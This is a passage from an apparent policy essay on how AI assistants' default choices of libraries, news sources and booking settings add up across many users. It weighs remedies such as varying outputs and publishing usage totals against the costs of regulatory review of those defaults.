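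The last condition is also doubtful, because public registries already record downloads of many libraries. A volunteer can see the total falling, though she can't tell how much of the fall comes from an assistant's default. The case meets the second condition for website owners and may meet the first, but there is little reason to expect it to meet the third. Publishing the assistant's choices would probably be enough.

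### An assistant's usual news sources

Now suppose that an assistant answers questions about local politics mainly from two national newspapers. A small news site in a town of 20,000 people costs $300,000 a year to run and earns $240,000, so it closes. The shortfall is $3 per resident. By the test used for the railway, the closure wastes value if the average resident would pay more than another $3 a year to have reporters at council meetings. Residents who never read the site may still benefit, because officials behave better when they expect reporters to notice.

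Losing a local news site is harder to reverse than losing a library, because reporters find other jobs and take their knowledge of the town with them. No single question from a reader makes a difference, and $3 is a small sum, though nobody has measured what people would pay. Which sources an AI summary uses may affect the site's income less than the fact that readers seldom click through to them. A fairer choice of sources would therefore give readers a wider range of views but might do little to keep the local site open.

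Some countries have bodies that consider the total, at least in part. British ministers, for example, can order a review of a merger between news companies if it might leave too few independent voices. But an AI assistant can reduce the variety of news people see without a merger.

The news case comes closer than the library case to meeting all four conditions, but a reviewing body would also be most dangerous there. A government that could tell an assistant which newspapers to cite could favour the ones that supported it. A safer rule would require developers to publish how often their assistants use each source, without dictating which sources they use.

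### Remedies without a collective decision

Developers and users can do several things about defaults without a vote or a regulator.

An assistant could ask the user. This works well for a few choices that are hard to undo and on which people differ, but badly when it means thirty questions about a booking form. Asking removes the assistant's bias, but it doesn't remove Kahn's problem. A clinic owner who is asked about a deposit will think about her own missed appointments, not about the combined effect of many clinics requiring deposits, just as Kahn's travellers each considered only their own trips.

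An assistant could also *vary its output*. In the earlier example, 55% of a million weekly users preferred library A, and B needed 100,000 uses a week to survive. If the assistant picks B a tenth of the time, B gets its 100,000 uses and the assistant pleases

(0.9 × 55%) + (0.1 × 45%) = 54%

of users, compared with 55% if it always picks A. B's survival therefore costs one percentage point of satisfaction. This is a good bargain if the two libraries are about equally good. It would be a terrible one for doses of medicine. The developer would also have to decide which options deserve to survive, which is a large decision of its own.

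*Publishing totals* takes little effort, and it would let the volunteers behind B learn why demand had fallen. Researchers could also check whether a model update had moved a market. But information changes what individuals do only if it changes what is best for them. Showing each carrier's spare room helped in the simulated freight market because each shipper could then avoid full trucks. A clinic owner who learns that 70% of sites charge a deposit has no new reason to drop hers, and may conclude that deposits are normal.

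Finally, companies could make it easy to switch to a different default or to another company's assistant. This helps people who know what they want, but not the clinic owner who never notices the database. A rival assistant may also tend to make the same choices, and switching comes too late once the alternative is gone.

Of these, only varying the output can keep an option available while each user still chooses individually. The others are better for finding the few defaults that warrant a collective decision.

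### The case against review

Critics of review would say that it could easily do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. AI companies update their models often, and a study that took four and a half years would describe an assistant that nobody used any more. Merger review shows that a review can be quick. The authorities ask one fairly narrow question, and companies wait only 10 to 30 days before closing a deal unless the authorities want a closer look. The environmental studies addressed a much broader question under a constant threat of lawsuits.

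Interested parties can also take over a review. Kavanaugh complained, in a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law, that opponents of projects who use environmental law to delay them "may not always be entirely motivated by concern for the environment". Wheat growers voted for a scheme that kept the price of their own crop high. If a panel could change which payment service an assistant recommends, every payment company would want a seat or an ally on it. Wolf's warning that public bodies fail in their own ways applies especially when a single decision is worth millions of sales.

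Review could also freeze good defaults or delay better ones. Suppose a developer wants to replace its coding assistant's default login library with a safer one that would prevent one break-in for every 1,000 sites. If the assistant builds 100,000 sites a week, a four-week wait would allow 400 more break-ins. A rule requiring companies to seek approval for every change would regularly do this kind of damage, and few people would notice because each delay would look minor.

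A sensible rule would therefore let most changes go ahead and review the totals afterwards. Like Lindblom's method, this works for a default library or the order in which a page lists doctors, but not for losses that are hard to undo. Before 1976, American authorities had to challenge many mergers after they had happened, and companies hurried to combine their operations before anyone could object. One challenge to a gas company that had bought its only potential rival lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.
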